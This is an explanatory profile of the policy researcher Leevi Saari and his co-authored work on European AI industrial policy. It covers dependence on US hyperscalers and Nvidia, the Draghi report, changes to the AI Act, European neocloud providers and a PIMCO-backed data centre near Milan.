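# Leevi Saari and His Research on European AI Policy and Technology Concentration

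## Who is Leevi Saari, and what does he study?

Leevi Saari researches European technology policy. He is working on a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam and holds an EU policy fellowship at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York. He writes in English and Finnish about the political economy of artificial intelligence, which covers who pays for AI, who owns the infrastructure it runs on and who receives the income. In most of this work, he asks who gains when Europe spends public money on AI.

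His answer, developed mostly with co-authors, is that much of the gain goes to a few US companies.

### The basic terms, in one example

A tenant in Tampere pastes a long letter from the housing office into a chatbot and asks for a short version. The chatbot uses an AI model, a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn the letter into a reply, one fragment of a word at a time. Those numbers started out random, and the developer set them by *training* the model. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips worked through a huge body of text, predicting each next fragment, and the software adjusted the numbers to improve the predictions.

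When the tenant presses enter, the chips run the letter through the trained model's numbers and return a summary. This step is called *inference*. It takes seconds and costs very little, but each new summary requires another run, and a model that a developer trained once may run many millions of times.

Many AI companies rent their chips from a *hyperscaler*, a very large cloud computing company, which here mainly means Amazon, Microsoft or Google. So the tenant's request can earn money for a US company even if a European firm built the chatbot.

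*Industrial policy* is a government's effort to build and steer an industry. In this case, the state might pay for the supercomputer that trains the model, or tell the housing office to buy a European chatbot. In *Political Economy of the Private AI*, the slides for a talk in Vienna, Saari and Wu (2026) sum up the problem as "Where does the model live?" Public money can pay for training once, but whoever owns the servers the model runs on collects fees for as long as people use it.

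### From the European Parliament to Amsterdam

Before his doctorate, Saari held research positions at the universities of Helsinki, Tampere and Oxford and worked as a policy adviser in the European Parliament, according to the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a social-democratic think tank in Brussels that has published his work. FEPS gives no dates, so the order of these jobs is unclear.

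In the Parliament he advised a vice-chair of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, which sat from 2020 to 2022. The committee studied AI and made recommendations; it did not write laws. Saari's legislative work, as the AI Now Institute describes it, was on four other files:

- The Digital Markets Act restricts what the largest platforms may do to their rivals and business customers, for instance by banning them from ranking their own products above competitors'.
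- The Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the biggest ones to assess and reduce the risks their services create.
- The Data Act gives people and companies access to the data that their connected devices produce, and makes it easier to switch from one cloud provider to another.
- The AI Act forces companies to assess and mitigate the risks of their AI systems, under threat of heavy fines or even bans, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) puts it.

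AI Now credits him with a leading role in "key technical negotiations", meetings where staff work out the wording of a law before the politicians agree to it. An adviser has no vote, but much of what a law will require takes shape at that stage. Of the four laws, the Data Act is closest to his later research, because its rules on switching cloud providers address customers' dependence on them.

By March 2024 he was a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam. The University of Amsterdam lists him in its programme group on political economy and transnational governance. According to FEPS, he studies the ideas, networks and tools of AI governance emerging across the Atlantic. The AI Now Institute was listing work under his name by July 2024. His biographies at the university, AI Now, FEPS and the technology and democracy website Tech Policy Press do not give his degrees, his thesis title or the year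 he joined AI Now.

### The 2024 review article

Saari's thinking is clearest in a long article in the Finnish journal *Poliittinen talous* ("Political Economy"). *Algoritmit, infrastruktuurit ja etiikan rajat* ("Algorithms, infrastructures and the limits of ethics") (Saari, 2024) surveys what political economists might study about AI. It came out on 7 March 2024, six days before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act.

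Saari's article is partly about what laws like the AI Act leave out. He writes that most AI policy aims at trustworthy AI, meaning systems that respect privacy, behave reliably and do not discriminate. He treats the AI Act as the most comprehensive Western attempt at this. He finds the whole debate valuable and timely, but hopelessly incomplete.

To show what is missing, Saari imagines a village at the dawn of history where somebody invents the axe. The villagers can argue about the axe as an object, including how to make it, which trees they may cut down with it, and how to keep it away from people who mean harm. Saari calls this the artefact level, and he thinks the debate on trustworthy AI mostly stays there. Politics at this level looks like a search for consensus, since everyone wants safe axes and the dispute is over how much inconvenience to accept for safety.

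The villagers can also ask who owns the axes, who profits from them, what it takes to make one, and what happens to those who used to fell trees with their bare hands. At this relational level, interests conflict, and the main concepts are power, dependence and ownership rather than fairness and transparency. Finally, the villagers can ask how carrying an axe rather than, say, a paintbrush changes them and the way they see the forest. Saari calls this the shaping level. He concedes that the scheme is not exhaustive and that real debates mix the levels.

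Nearly everything he has published since belongs to the relational level, and the article already contains the core of that work. He begins with how the gains from technology are distributed. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen hold that a productivity leap in one sector spreads prosperity to the others. Saari counters with *Power and Progress* (2023), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found that the gains from new technology have often gone to its owners, and that political choices decide whether they spread. He is also dissatisfied with the literature on automation and unemployment. Its remedies, such as retraining or a basic income, help people adjust to whatever technology arrives, but nobody asks whether that technology could have taken another direction.

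As an example of people changing the direction of technology, Saari cites the 2023 Hollywood strikes, after which screenwriters won a contract that limits the use of AI to replace them. One victory by a well-organised profession is weak evidence that people can steer technology in general, and Saari does not claim that this is easy. Companies in the surveys he cites adopt AI largely to cut costs, including labour costs, so he concludes that pushing AI towards tools that make workers more productive would require new institutions.

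He then turns to concentration, the theme he has pursued furthest. Building a leading AI model takes skills, data, capital and computing power. Computing power had grown in importance fastest, because researchers had found that adding more of it was the most effective way to improve large neural networks. According to Saari, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in practice controlled the infrastructure needed to train and run the largest models. Those companies depended on Nvidia, which had more than 80% of the market for the graphics processors used in training in 2023. Nvidia depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which held over 58% of the chip manufacturing market in 2022.

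The figures come from press reports and other people's research, and one of them needs a correction. Saari writes that Amazon's cloud business produced 70% of the group's profits in 2023, but the article he cites gives that figure for the second quarter only. His general point, that cloud computing had become extremely profitable, does not depend on it.

Saari also addresses an objection that could defeat his argument. Some analysts expected models to shrink and open-source models to spread, which would make training resources less important and weaken the leading companies' hold. He replies that using models, not just training them, takes computing power, so physical infrastructure is unlikely to become less important. He later developed this point in his work with Boxi Wu on inference. The 2024 argument is incomplete, however, because it gives a reason to expect continued demand for computing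 power but does not show that the same three companies must supply it.

Competition authorities in France, Britain and the United States had begun to look into AI markets, and many proposals aimed to increase transparency or remove legal, technical and commercial barriers to competition. Saari is cautious about these remedies and leaves open how much fairer rules can achieve. A rival that is free to enter the market may still lack the computers it needs, or find that potential customers have built their whole organisation around another company's services. The same doubt applies to the Digital Markets Act, which he had helped to negotiate and which is also a law about fairer rules.

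Saari discusses the shaping level more briefly, focusing on what happens to judgement when algorithms enter public administration. A common safeguard is to keep a human in charge of each decision. Saari points out that this conflicts with the reason many organisations buy the system, which is to need fewer people. He borrows a dilemma from the writer Cory Doctorow: either the system works so well that the human supervisor loses the ability to question it, or it works so badly that it never delivers the promised savings.

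Saari says he leaves out the debate on AI safety, which he describes as concern about threats to humanity's existence, such as AI escaping human control. He notes that this concern had moved from the margins to the leading AI companies and into international politics, especially in Britain.

The article is a review with no new data, and the journal printed it among its review and discussion pieces, separately from the issue's peer-reviewed article. The editors, Ylönen and Nordström (2024), in *Globaali poliittinen talous*, welcomed it as more analytical than much of the international writing on AI politics. Matti Ylönen had already written a piece with Saari in 2020, on corporate power and its future, for the Finnish journal *Futura*. That piece suggests that Saari's interest in large companies came before his interest in AI computing, or at least alongside it.

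Since then he has written a good deal for policy readers. In October 2024 the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation, a social-democratic think tank in Finland, published his essay *Tekoälyhaaveista tekoälyrealismiin* ("From AI dreams to AI realism") on Europe's options after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness (Saari, 2024). In it he warns that an ill-considered rush into AI could deepen Europe's dependence and disrupt social structures that work. FEPS also lists a set of recommendations on EU digital policy from December 2024 and an essay on the AI bubble from May 2026. The Vienna slides cite a forthcoming work of his on Nvidia in Europe.

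### AI Now and the co-authors

The AI Now Institute describes its output as "diagnosis and actionable policy research". Its staff study the AI industry to recommend what governments should do about it, and they comment on current disputes in the press. Saari drew on the institute's work before he was credited on any of it. The 2024 review supports his claims about computing power by citing *Computational Power and AI*, a report that Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West wrote for the institute in 2023. Myers West is now AI Now's co-executive director.

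Among Saari's co-authors, Frederike Kaltheuner is his closest link to the AI Now Institute. The *Financial Times* described her in February 2025 as the institute's senior EU and global governance lead. She, Saari, Amba Kak and Myers West edited its 2024 collection on European industrial policy and wrote the opening chapter, *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy*. Kaltheuner and Saari, who has experience of how the EU drafts its laws, have since written together about Europe's dependence on US cloud providers.

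In a 2023 paper with Vili Lehdonvirta and Zoe Hawkins, Boxi Wu studied how trade and security politics shape where US and Chinese cloud companies put their data centres. Saari cites the paper in his review. His joint study with Wu identifies the European companies that rent out computing power for AI and examines the market they compete in and the obstacles they face.

SOMO, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, is another Amsterdam organisation that works on many of the same issues. It has investigated large companies since 1973, according to its *About us* page. Its senior tech researcher, Margarida Silva, has published on Amazon's hold over European online shopping. In *Challenging Big Tech*, SOMO calls for breaking up the technology companies' monopoly power and for public investment in alternatives. Saari shares SOMO's concern about concentration, but his biographies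 list no post there.

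## What did he and his co-authors want Europe to change in 2024 and 2025?

In his March 2024 review, Saari described how a few companies had come to control AI computing, but he said little about what Europe should do. He took that up in *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), a twelve-chapter collection that the AI Now Institute published on 15 October. The contents page lists him as an author of only the opening chapter, which he wrote with his three fellow editors. The other eleven chapters are by writers of differing politics, so their proposals are not necessarily his. Saari published his Finnish essay, *Tekoälyhaaveista tekoälyrealismiin*, on the same day as the collection.

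### Draghi's case for scale

Both texts respond to a report that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, had delivered a month earlier. The European Commission had asked him how to make Europe's economy more competitive. Draghi proposed an extra €800 billion of public and private investment a year, along with reforms to trade, regulation and the internal market. According to ANSA's (2024) summary of the report, Europe had to change course or accept a "slow agony". Draghi saw AI as a "window" for regaining the ground Europe had lost in the internet era.

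Draghi traces almost all of Europe's productivity lag behind the US to the technology sector, and he sees the same pattern in AI. In a speech reported by LaPresse (2025), he said the US had produced 40 major foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three.

In a passage reproduced by Roucher in *Draghi report*, Draghi gives three reasons for Europe to build its own technology sector even though others are far ahead. Europe needs its own suppliers in areas such as security and encryption. A weak technology sector also holds back innovation in other fields, including pharmaceuticals, energy and defence. Finally, he thinks European companies can still lead in parts of the AI market, since Europe hosts around 22% of worldwide activity in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services.

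Draghi wants competition policy to let European companies grow and merge. He also wants AI developers to cooperate with large companies in sectors such as carmaking and telecoms, with protection from antitrust enforcement. He warns that without change the EU risks "becoming completely dependent on AI models developed abroad", as quoted in heise online's *Draghi competition report*.

### Why the authors reject competitiveness as the goal

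Saari and his co-authors share the worry about dependence but question the goal of competitiveness. In the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute collection, they recall that the economist Paul Krugman called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" in the early 1990s, when the Commission's president, Jacques Delors, was blaming Europe's troubles on too little high-tech investment. When two companies compete for the same customer, everybody can see who won, but with whole economies, they argue, it is rarely obvious who is competing or what they should be competing over. A German carmaker that cuts its costs by using a US company's AI model becomes more competitive, but it also makes Europe more dependent.

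They find the same vagueness in "sovereignty" and "AI". "Sovereignty" can refer to a state's powers, control over data or freedom of action abroad. A call for more AI adoption covers both small models that need few resources and giant ones that need a data centre.

Saari and his co-authors also question whether the investment would pay off. Citing Acemoglu, they write that careful studies find productivity gains that are significant but smaller than the industry promises. This is a good reason to demand evidence before spending billions, but it does not rebut Draghi, because even a modest gain widens the gap if US companies get it and European ones don't.

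They want Europe to replace competitiveness with a "public-interest vision" that would settle who should benefit from AI and who gets to decide, but they do not supply one. The chapter ends with open questions, including what kind of digital future Europe wants, so their alternative is even less defined than the goal they reject. They make a stronger argument about what public money should not do.

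### Who captures the money, and on what conditions

If government spending has no clear purpose, they expect it to be incoherent, to go mainly to the companies that already dominate, or to shift towards surveillance and policing technology. They discuss the second possibility in the most detail.

Suppose a government gives a grant to a European start-up that builds a model. The start-up spends part of the grant on computing, most likely on Nvidia chips. To sell worldwide, it needs a way to reach customers and enough computing power to serve them. Hyperscalers have the computing power, and they run online catalogues where developers choose a model and pay to use it. If the start-up does well, a larger company may buy it, or hire its staff and license its technology.

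For this reason the authors doubt that more start-ups would reduce concentration. They draw on the economist Cecilia Rikap, who wrote the collection's second chapter and describes a fixed core of large technology companies surrounded by a "turbulent periphery". The core companies control the data, distribution and computing that the periphery needs, so they can steer what start-ups build and take much of the profit.

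Their main precedent is the European Chips Act, which supports semiconductor production. Drawing on SOMO's investigations, Margarida Silva and Jeroen Merk show in their chapter that the law attached no social, environmental or redistributive conditions to its subsidies and kept the public out of the negotiations. This is good evidence of careless subsidy, but weaker evidence about AI, because in 2024 the EU had spent too little on AI for anyone to trace where the money ended up.

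Saari and his co-authors propose attaching conditions to public funding and to public land, water and energy. Companies would have to meet standards on accountability, climate and labour, and might have to release publicly funded AI openly. Trade unions, civil society and affected communities would help write the conditions, and the public could check whether companies complied. The authors also want tougher enforcement of competition and data protection law, arguing that weak enforcement helped create today's concentration. However, they set no thresholds or penalties, and they do not consider what happens if a company turns the money down because the conditions are too heavy.

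Draghi is closer to them here than the argument over competitiveness suggests. He too calls for trade unions and civil society to help set goals, and he proposes giving small companies public "computing capital" in return for equity options or royalties, which is itself a condition. They mainly disagree about size. Draghi would shelter cooperation between large European companies from antitrust law, whereas Saari and his co-authors expect a policy built on scale to entrench companies that are already big. Their findings do support Draghi on one point, because they concede that Europe lacks the deep pool of capital that pays for growing AI companies in the US, and conditions on subsidies cannot supply it.

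Events have not settled the dispute, because the EU has carried out little of Draghi's programme. A year after the report, it had carried out about 11% of his 383 proposals, according to an independent tracker cited in Particle's *Draghi Warns EU Is Falling Further Behind* (2025).

### How European model developers position themselves

In the chapter, the authors analysed a sample of prominent European AI companies and found that most young companies were moving away from training advanced models and towards the application layer, meaning products for end users built on existing models. Mistral AI in France and DeepL in Germany were among the exceptions, but even they were under pressure, because customers have less reason to pay for a subscription when they can download Meta's Llama models. Germany's Aleph Alpha had just announced that it would switch from training its own models to helping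 customers use AI.

The remaining developers looked for markets where they would not compete directly with the hyperscalers. They sold to governments and large businesses, or worked with established industrial companies, as Owkin did with Sanofi on drug discovery and Helsing with Saab on defence. They also advertised compliance, control over data and "Europeanness". Strict European rules therefore help them against US rivals, but they also have reason to press for interpretations that suit them. The authors doubt that the advantage will last, since the hyperscalers were already courting the same customers.

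Saari looked at these companies more closely in December 2024, in a chapter he wrote alone for a joint study. He compared the two best-known US model developers with two European ones:

| Developer | Computing power | Main investors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Anthropic (US) | Google and Amazon | Google and Amazon |
| Mistral AI (France) | An EU supercomputer for experiments, neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Scaleway, and all three hyperscalers | The French public investment bank, French private capital and US venture capital |
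| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Its own data centre, with some chips from Cerebras | The supermarket owner Dieter Schwarz, the publisher Burda and the software company SAP |

Europeans had thus avoided depending on a single hyperscaler, but they still depended on the US. CoreWeave and Cerebras are American, and Saari names Nvidia as the "ultimate beneficiary" of European AI development. He and his co-authors had already concluded in October that, for the largest markets, "this flicker of diversity vanishes as scale increases". To reach customers worldwide, Mistral offered its models through Microsoft, and Finland's Silo AI offered its own through Google.

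Saari adds that investors in start-ups often make their money by selling the company to a larger one, so the owners of a European developer may welcome a takeover. Regulators who block such a sale have to overrule the owners of the company they hope to protect, and critics will accuse them of scaring off investment.

### The December 2024 study

The chapter is part of a broader programme, *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (Bria, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), which has nine authors. Saari's co-authors are Francesca Bria, Johnny Ryan, Sophie Bloemen, Matthias Pfeffer and Annarosa Pesole, along with Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch, who wrote a chapter together. Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk, Marie Hasdenteufel and Justin Nogarede edited the publication for FEPS and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German social-democratic foundation.

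Their main recommendations are:

- **Infrastructure:** The EU should build a "EuroStack", a set of European technologies running from chips and cloud computing to AI and data. Public institutions should be early customers.
- **Shared ownership:** Governments should fund "digital commons", open systems that their users help to run, and rewrite procurement rules to favour them.
- **AI spending:** Anyone who uses public computing power should accept conditions on sustainability, non-discrimination and sharing the benefits with the public.
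- **Enforcement:** Regulators should apply existing data protection law in full, which would switch off platforms' recommendation algorithms by default.
- **Media:** The EU should build a platform for trustworthy news from public and licensed broadcasters.
- **Work:** The EU should extend the rules on algorithmic management from platform workers to everyone whose boss uses such software.

In his own contribution, on competition law, Saari argues that concentration is "constitutive" of today's AI because the same companies hold strong positions in hardware, infrastructure, models and distribution. Removing one obstacle to competition leaves the others in place. He also argues that authorities do not use their powers while a market is still open, and that those powers no longer work once a few companies are entrenched. He therefore wants the Commission to assess how all of a company's businesses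 work together, coordinate its own departments, and close the loophole for deals that amount to mergers but are not called mergers. He also wants it to support alternative infrastructure providers.

Saari thinks competition law can play only a defensive role against concentration. It can keep room for alternatives, but democratic politics has to decide which ones to pursue. Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch address which alternatives to pursue in their chapter on "conditional computing". Their model is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower and uses AMD chips with open-source software. LUMI shows that a public buyer can obtain cleaner energy and more open software, although AMD, like Nvidia, is a US company.

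Saari also thought that if enthusiasm for ever-larger models faded, Europe could choose its uses of AI more carefully, without huge investments to justify. Investors have not pulled back. Worldwide venture investment reached $189 billion in February 2026, the highest monthly total on record, according to Human x AI (2026).

Neither of his 2024 chapters discusses catastrophic risk from AI. They mention artificial general intelligence only as the payoff the largest developers are betting on.

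### The newsletter and the AI Continent Action Plan

In November 2024, AI Now started *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, a newsletter on European AI policy. Saari and Kaltheuner covered events as they happened, and from April 2025 Saari was the only person named in the byline alongside the institute.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled financial markets with a model that appeared much cheaper to train, which suggested that Europe might be able to catch up. The AI Now Institute's *DeepSeek and Trump 2.0* argued that more efficient training would not end concentrated market power. This fits Saari's December chapter, in which training costs are only one source of that power. *Europe between DeepSeek and Trump*, an IPS Journal article drawn from the newsletter, called "simply pouring billions into AI" a lazy and harmful way to preserve the status quo. It called for the EU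 to enforce its digital laws against dominant companies instead, but acknowledged that this had become harder because the Trump administration might retaliate.

The April newsletter covered the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), dated 9 April. The plan relies on two kinds of computing site, AI Factories and Gigafactories. AI Factories are centres built around the EU's public supercomputers, where companies and universities can get computing power, data and expert help. They are meant for training and fine-tuning models, with a budget of €10 billion for 2021–2027 and at least 13 sites in operation by 2026, according to the Commission's summary of the plan. Gigafactories are far larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission launches AI Continent Action Plan* (2025).

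The Commission hoped to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories as part of a €200 billion programme called InvestAI. CSIS's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* shows that most of the €200 billion consists of private pledges, so the total is a poor measure of what the EU itself will spend.

Reactions were mixed. Torchio, in *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan*, called it a step in the right direction but feared that its breadth would weaken it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, pointed out that few European companies besides Mistral had the experience to make full use of a gigafactory. Open Future, in *From AI Factories to Public Value*, comes closest to Saari's view. It welcomes the attention to funding but argues that policymakers must also look at how the money shapes AI development.

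*A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026), by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), poses a sharper challenge. It agrees that the EU has largely copied the American model, but argues that investment chiefly determines the kind of technology a country gets, and that Europe invests little. By that reasoning, Europe needs to spend more to get the different kind of AI that Saari and his co-authors want.

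In October 2025 the EU's supercomputing body extended the network of AI factories to 19, which on paper exceeds the plan's target. The Commission followed up in June 2026 by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to expand Europe's cloud and AI computing capacity.

### Rewriting the AI Act

Draghi had also named the AI Act as a burden on technology companies only a month after it took effect (Lazaro Cabrera, 2025, *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*). The Commission then began to "simplify" its digital laws. In June 2025, Saari and the AI Now Institute described a "playbook for hollowing out the AI Act" in the subtitle of *"Simplification" of the AI Act and Mistral Compute*.

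They wrote before the Commission published its proposal on 19 November. The proposal was part of a package that Cooley (2025) describes as easing compliance and adjusting deadlines before the Act's full application in August 2026. Lewis Silkin reports that governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The EU has since approved the changes, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

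The changes give some support to the description "hollowing out." They postpone rules for AI in products such as toys until August 2028 and exempt industrial machinery that product-safety law already covers, according to *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations*. Parliament's amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems, those the Act regulates most heavily, by sixteen months to December 2027, and those rules will protect nobody until then.

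But the Act's structure survives. According to Fudan University, the European Parliament's research service regards the changes as targeted adjustments. An article on the EU's Transition Pathways platform cites new action against "nudification" systems, which make fake nude images of people, as a sign that Europe still regulates AI, but more selectively. "Weakening and delaying" would describe the result better than "hollowing out". Saari and his co-authors had never thought the Act strong, and in 2024 they complained of its loopholes for police, migration control and security agencies.

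### Mistral's cloud and ASML's money

The same June newsletter covered Mistral Compute, the French AI company's move into renting out computing power. Saari and his co-authors had partly anticipated this in 2024, when they noted that Mistral was shifting from selling models towards running a platform for software developers. Mistral Compute goes further, because it could let the company reach customers without going through Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

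In September 2025, the Dutch company ASML invested in Mistral. ASML makes the machines that chip manufacturers need for the most advanced processors, which the 2024 chapter called almost Europe's only lever over AI hardware. A Bloomberg columnist, quoted by the AI Now Institute, praised the deal as a better blueprint than subsidies and said it showed there were alternatives to what Saari called the "voracious pressures" of US venture capital. Only that phrase is Saari's. It fits his concern with who finances AI companies and what those investors expect in return, but it is not an endorsement of the deal. Mistral's earlier backers included the US firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, and ASML's investment did not replace them.

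Human x AI reports that Mistral has since borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data centre near Paris and aims for 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of 2027. The site will use 13,800 Nvidia processors, so Mistral is becoming more independent of the hyperscalers but still buys its chips from the US. In its April 2026 policy playbook, *European AI*, the company also asks for both public and private money for European AI infrastructure.

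## Why might public money for AI computing end up helping US cloud companies?

Mistral is building data centres so that it can run its models on its own machines. Few European developers can afford that, and EU programmes have mainly helped them train models. In *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung in May 2026, Saari and Wu write of "handover blindness", in which public money pays to create a model but policymakers overlook whose computers will run it afterwards.

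### From a public supercomputer to a commercial cloud

Suppose a company in Helsinki trains a language model on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer whose chips taxpayers paid for. After training, the company still needs machines to run the model for customers. Their chips must be available at any hour, handle surges in demand and be close enough to users to reply quickly. A supercomputer designed for a few enormous jobs is poorly suited to this work, and when Saari and Wu wrote, officials were still debating to what extent AI Factories and gigafactories could do it.

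So the company copies its model to a hyperscaler's cloud. Its engineers have probably worked with those systems before, its customers may already use them, and start-ups often get free credits at first. From then on, the hyperscaler charges for the computing the model uses, while the public supercomputer runs other jobs.

Saari and Wu present this as a general pattern and do not trace a real model through it. They also do not estimate how customers' payments are split between the developer and the cloud company, so the size of the loss is unknown. Their claim that a model is likely to end up on a US cloud is better supported, because US hyperscalers hold about 70% of the European cloud market. According to the European Commission's proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act, European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since.

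Those shares cover all cloud computing, including ordinary data storage. Nobody has systematic figures for AI computing alone. AI computing needs different buildings because a rack of AI chips often draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack of conventional servers draws roughly 5 to 15.

### Nineteen possible alternatives

Most of the study is about companies that could replace the hyperscalers as hosts for such models. Saari and Wu collected public information in November 2025 on 19 providers that offer or plan AI computing in Europe. Thirteen are neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. Many neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners and already owned suitable chips. The other six are conventional European cloud companies, such as OVHcloud and Hetzner, that are adding AI chips to their range.

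Only eight of the 13 neoclouds have their headquarters in the EU, and two of the biggest, CoreWeave and Crusoe, are American. Saari and Wu chose the 19 companies in their sample for their market position, recent announcements and prominence in EU policy debates, then checked the list with experts. They call the research exploratory and warn against reading it as a comprehensive summary of the market, so any percentage from the sample describes only those 19 companies.

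The providers have several ways of avoiding direct competition with the hyperscalers, and many combine them. Some specialise in customers who care where their data is stored, such as hospitals and defence ministries. Others move from renting out chips alone to selling complete AI services, as Scaleway does for French AI companies and Mistral Compute intends to. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai match owners of spare chips with people who want to rent them.

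The fourth strategy, consolidation, is less clear. Saari and Wu's summary describes small providers combining to gain scale, but their table describes hyperscalers, telecoms companies or governments absorbing them. Most of their examples are partnerships, and such partnerships have continued. Stan (2026) reports in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* that in November 2026 two companies from the sample, Verda and Nscale, joined Nokia, Telia and Skeleton in a bid for a gigafactory.

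Neoclouds struggle to compete with hyperscalers despite charging less. Saari and Wu cite an estimate by the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, that a server with Nvidia's H100 chips cost $98 an hour from a hyperscaler and $34 from a neocloud.

### Power, landlords and customers

Electricity limits all providers because grid connections and power plants take years to build, and local residents may have to pay for them. Ireland's energy regulator expects household electricity prices to rise by 8 to 21% over five years, largely because of data centres, while prices for data centres and other large users fall by 14%. Cheap power and land help explain why 14 of the 19 providers have capacity in the Nordic countries.

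Hyperscalers face the same shortage but get better terms from landlords. Many cloud companies rent space in buildings that specialist firms own and operate. Using data from the market research firm datacenterHawk, Saari and Wu estimate that hyperscalers pay about 25% less per kilowatt than other wholesale tenants in the EU and about 50% less than small ones. Part of the difference is an ordinary bulk discount, and part is that Microsoft is a safer tenant than a start-up that may fail within five years.

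The neoclouds' biggest customers are often the companies they hope to replace. Contracts with Microsoft and computing for OpenAI make up 62 to 77% of CoreWeave's revenue. Without sales to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, three large neoclouds (CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda) would have had a combined revenue of about $1 billion. Saari and Wu take these figures from *The Case Against Generative AI*, a newsletter article by the industry critic Ed Zitron. Two of the three companies are American, and comparable figures for smaller European providers are missing because customer data is confidential.

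### What an idle chip costs

AI chips lose value fast, which makes unused capacity expensive. Saari and Wu give the example of a $40,000 chip that becomes obsolete after two years. If customers use it constantly, the purchase price is $2.28 per hour of use. If they use it half the time, each paid hour has to recover $4.57. Over five years of constant use, the figure would fall to $0.91. These figures exclude electricity, buildings, staff and interest.

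The $34-an-hour server contains eight chips, so the neocloud earns about $4.25 per chip per hour. At half use, it would lose money on the two-year schedule even before electricity costs, but could recover the price of the chips on the five-year schedule.

Saari and Wu's schedules range from two to six years, and they note that providers expect older chips to keep working on less demanding jobs. Kaltheuner and Saari write in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (June 2026) that inference needs powerful chips but not the latest ones. If they are right, chips should last longer when used for inference, which is the work they want Europe to host, and the two-year example exaggerates the problem.

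Debt makes the problem worse. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their expansion with profits from other businesses. Neoclouds borrow, often with their chips as security, and must pay interest whether or not they have customers. So they look for "take-or-pay" contracts, in which a customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Few companies besides the hyperscalers can promise that for years ahead. If demand weakens, Saari and Wu expect many neoclouds to fail or merge, and hyperscalers to buy some of them cheaply.

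In his May 2026 essay for The Progressive Post, *The AI bubble is already here*, Saari applies this reasoning to the whole industry. He argues that the bubble is already changing the economy, so people are wrong to wait for it to burst. Large companies are absorbing start-ups, chip makers are financing their own customers, and governments are backing national champions. He also points out that each new query costs an AI company money, whereas an extra user of ordinary software costs almost nothing.

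Saari is less convincing when he describes demand as hard to find, since the leading developers' sales have grown several-fold in a year. But strong sales at OpenAI do not help a small provider in Marseille pay its interest, so the argument about neoclouds' debt does not depend on the whole industry being short of customers.

### Why Nvidia supports the neoclouds

About 78% of the providers in the sample, roughly 15 of the 19, have a strategic partnership with Nvidia. These partnerships can range from early access to new chips to Nvidia owning shares in the company, so the figure doesn't measure how strong the ties are. CoreWeave has very strong ties to Nvidia, which helped to finance it. CoreWeave bought Nvidia chips and then used them as security for loans to buy more.

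Kaltheuner and Saari explain that Nvidia needs other customers because a handful of US companies buy most of its data centre chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all developing their own. The neoclouds give it some of those customers. Saari and Wu conclude that Europe's search for sovereignty is largely replacing dependence on US cloud companies with dependence on a US chip company.

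Nvidia and the neoclouds also have different interests. Nvidia wants to launch a new chip every 12 to 18 months, and each launch lowers the value of the chips that neoclouds are still paying off. In the slides for Saari's March 2026 talk in Vienna, Saari and Wu compare Nvidia to a salesman who wants a taxi driver to buy a new car every year.

They also worry about DGX Cloud Lepton, a platform through which Nvidia offers customers computing power from many providers. It brings the providers business, but customers may stop caring whose chips they rent and choose on price alone. This may be less of a threat than they suggest. In an October 2025 social media post that they cite, the chip analysts SemiAnalysis reported that neoclouds had feared this would hurt their margins but no longer did.

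### The data centre near Milan

Saari and Wu's main case is a site at Lacchiarella, outside Milan. On 12 May 2025, the European Investment Fund, part of the EU's public lending group, and CDP Equity, an arm of Italy's development bank, announced they were putting €200 million into a data centre fund run by the asset manager PIMCO. Two days later, Apto, the PIMCO subsidiary that builds the fund's data centres, announced Italy's largest data centre campus, a €3.4 billion project at Lacchiarella.

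Apto has not disclosed who will use it. Saari and Wu asked Apto and both public investors, but got no answer before they finished writing. They infer that the tenant is a US hyperscaler, because a project of this size usually needs a large customer to sign a long lease before construction, and they know of no European company big enough. Apto's website also advertises data centres built to hyperscalers' specifications.

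They think three other explanations are unlikely but cannot rule them out. The timing of the two announcements could be a coincidence. PIMCO might be building without a customer in mind and hoping to find one later. Or Apto might be using a general design that suits many smaller tenants.

They are probably right that the tenant would be a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers already contract 70 to 75% of the capacity that specialist landlords build, so they are likely tenants for almost any large site. PIMCO's European property chief, Kirill Zavodov, told Cavestri, in *Pimco, Europe's data centre fund approaches 2 billion*, that developers have to work with hyperscalers from the purchase of a site to its construction. Mobile Europe's *PIMCO raising €750m European data centre fund* reported that the fund planned from the start to build "hyperscale" data centres, although that word can describe a building's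 size as well as its tenant.

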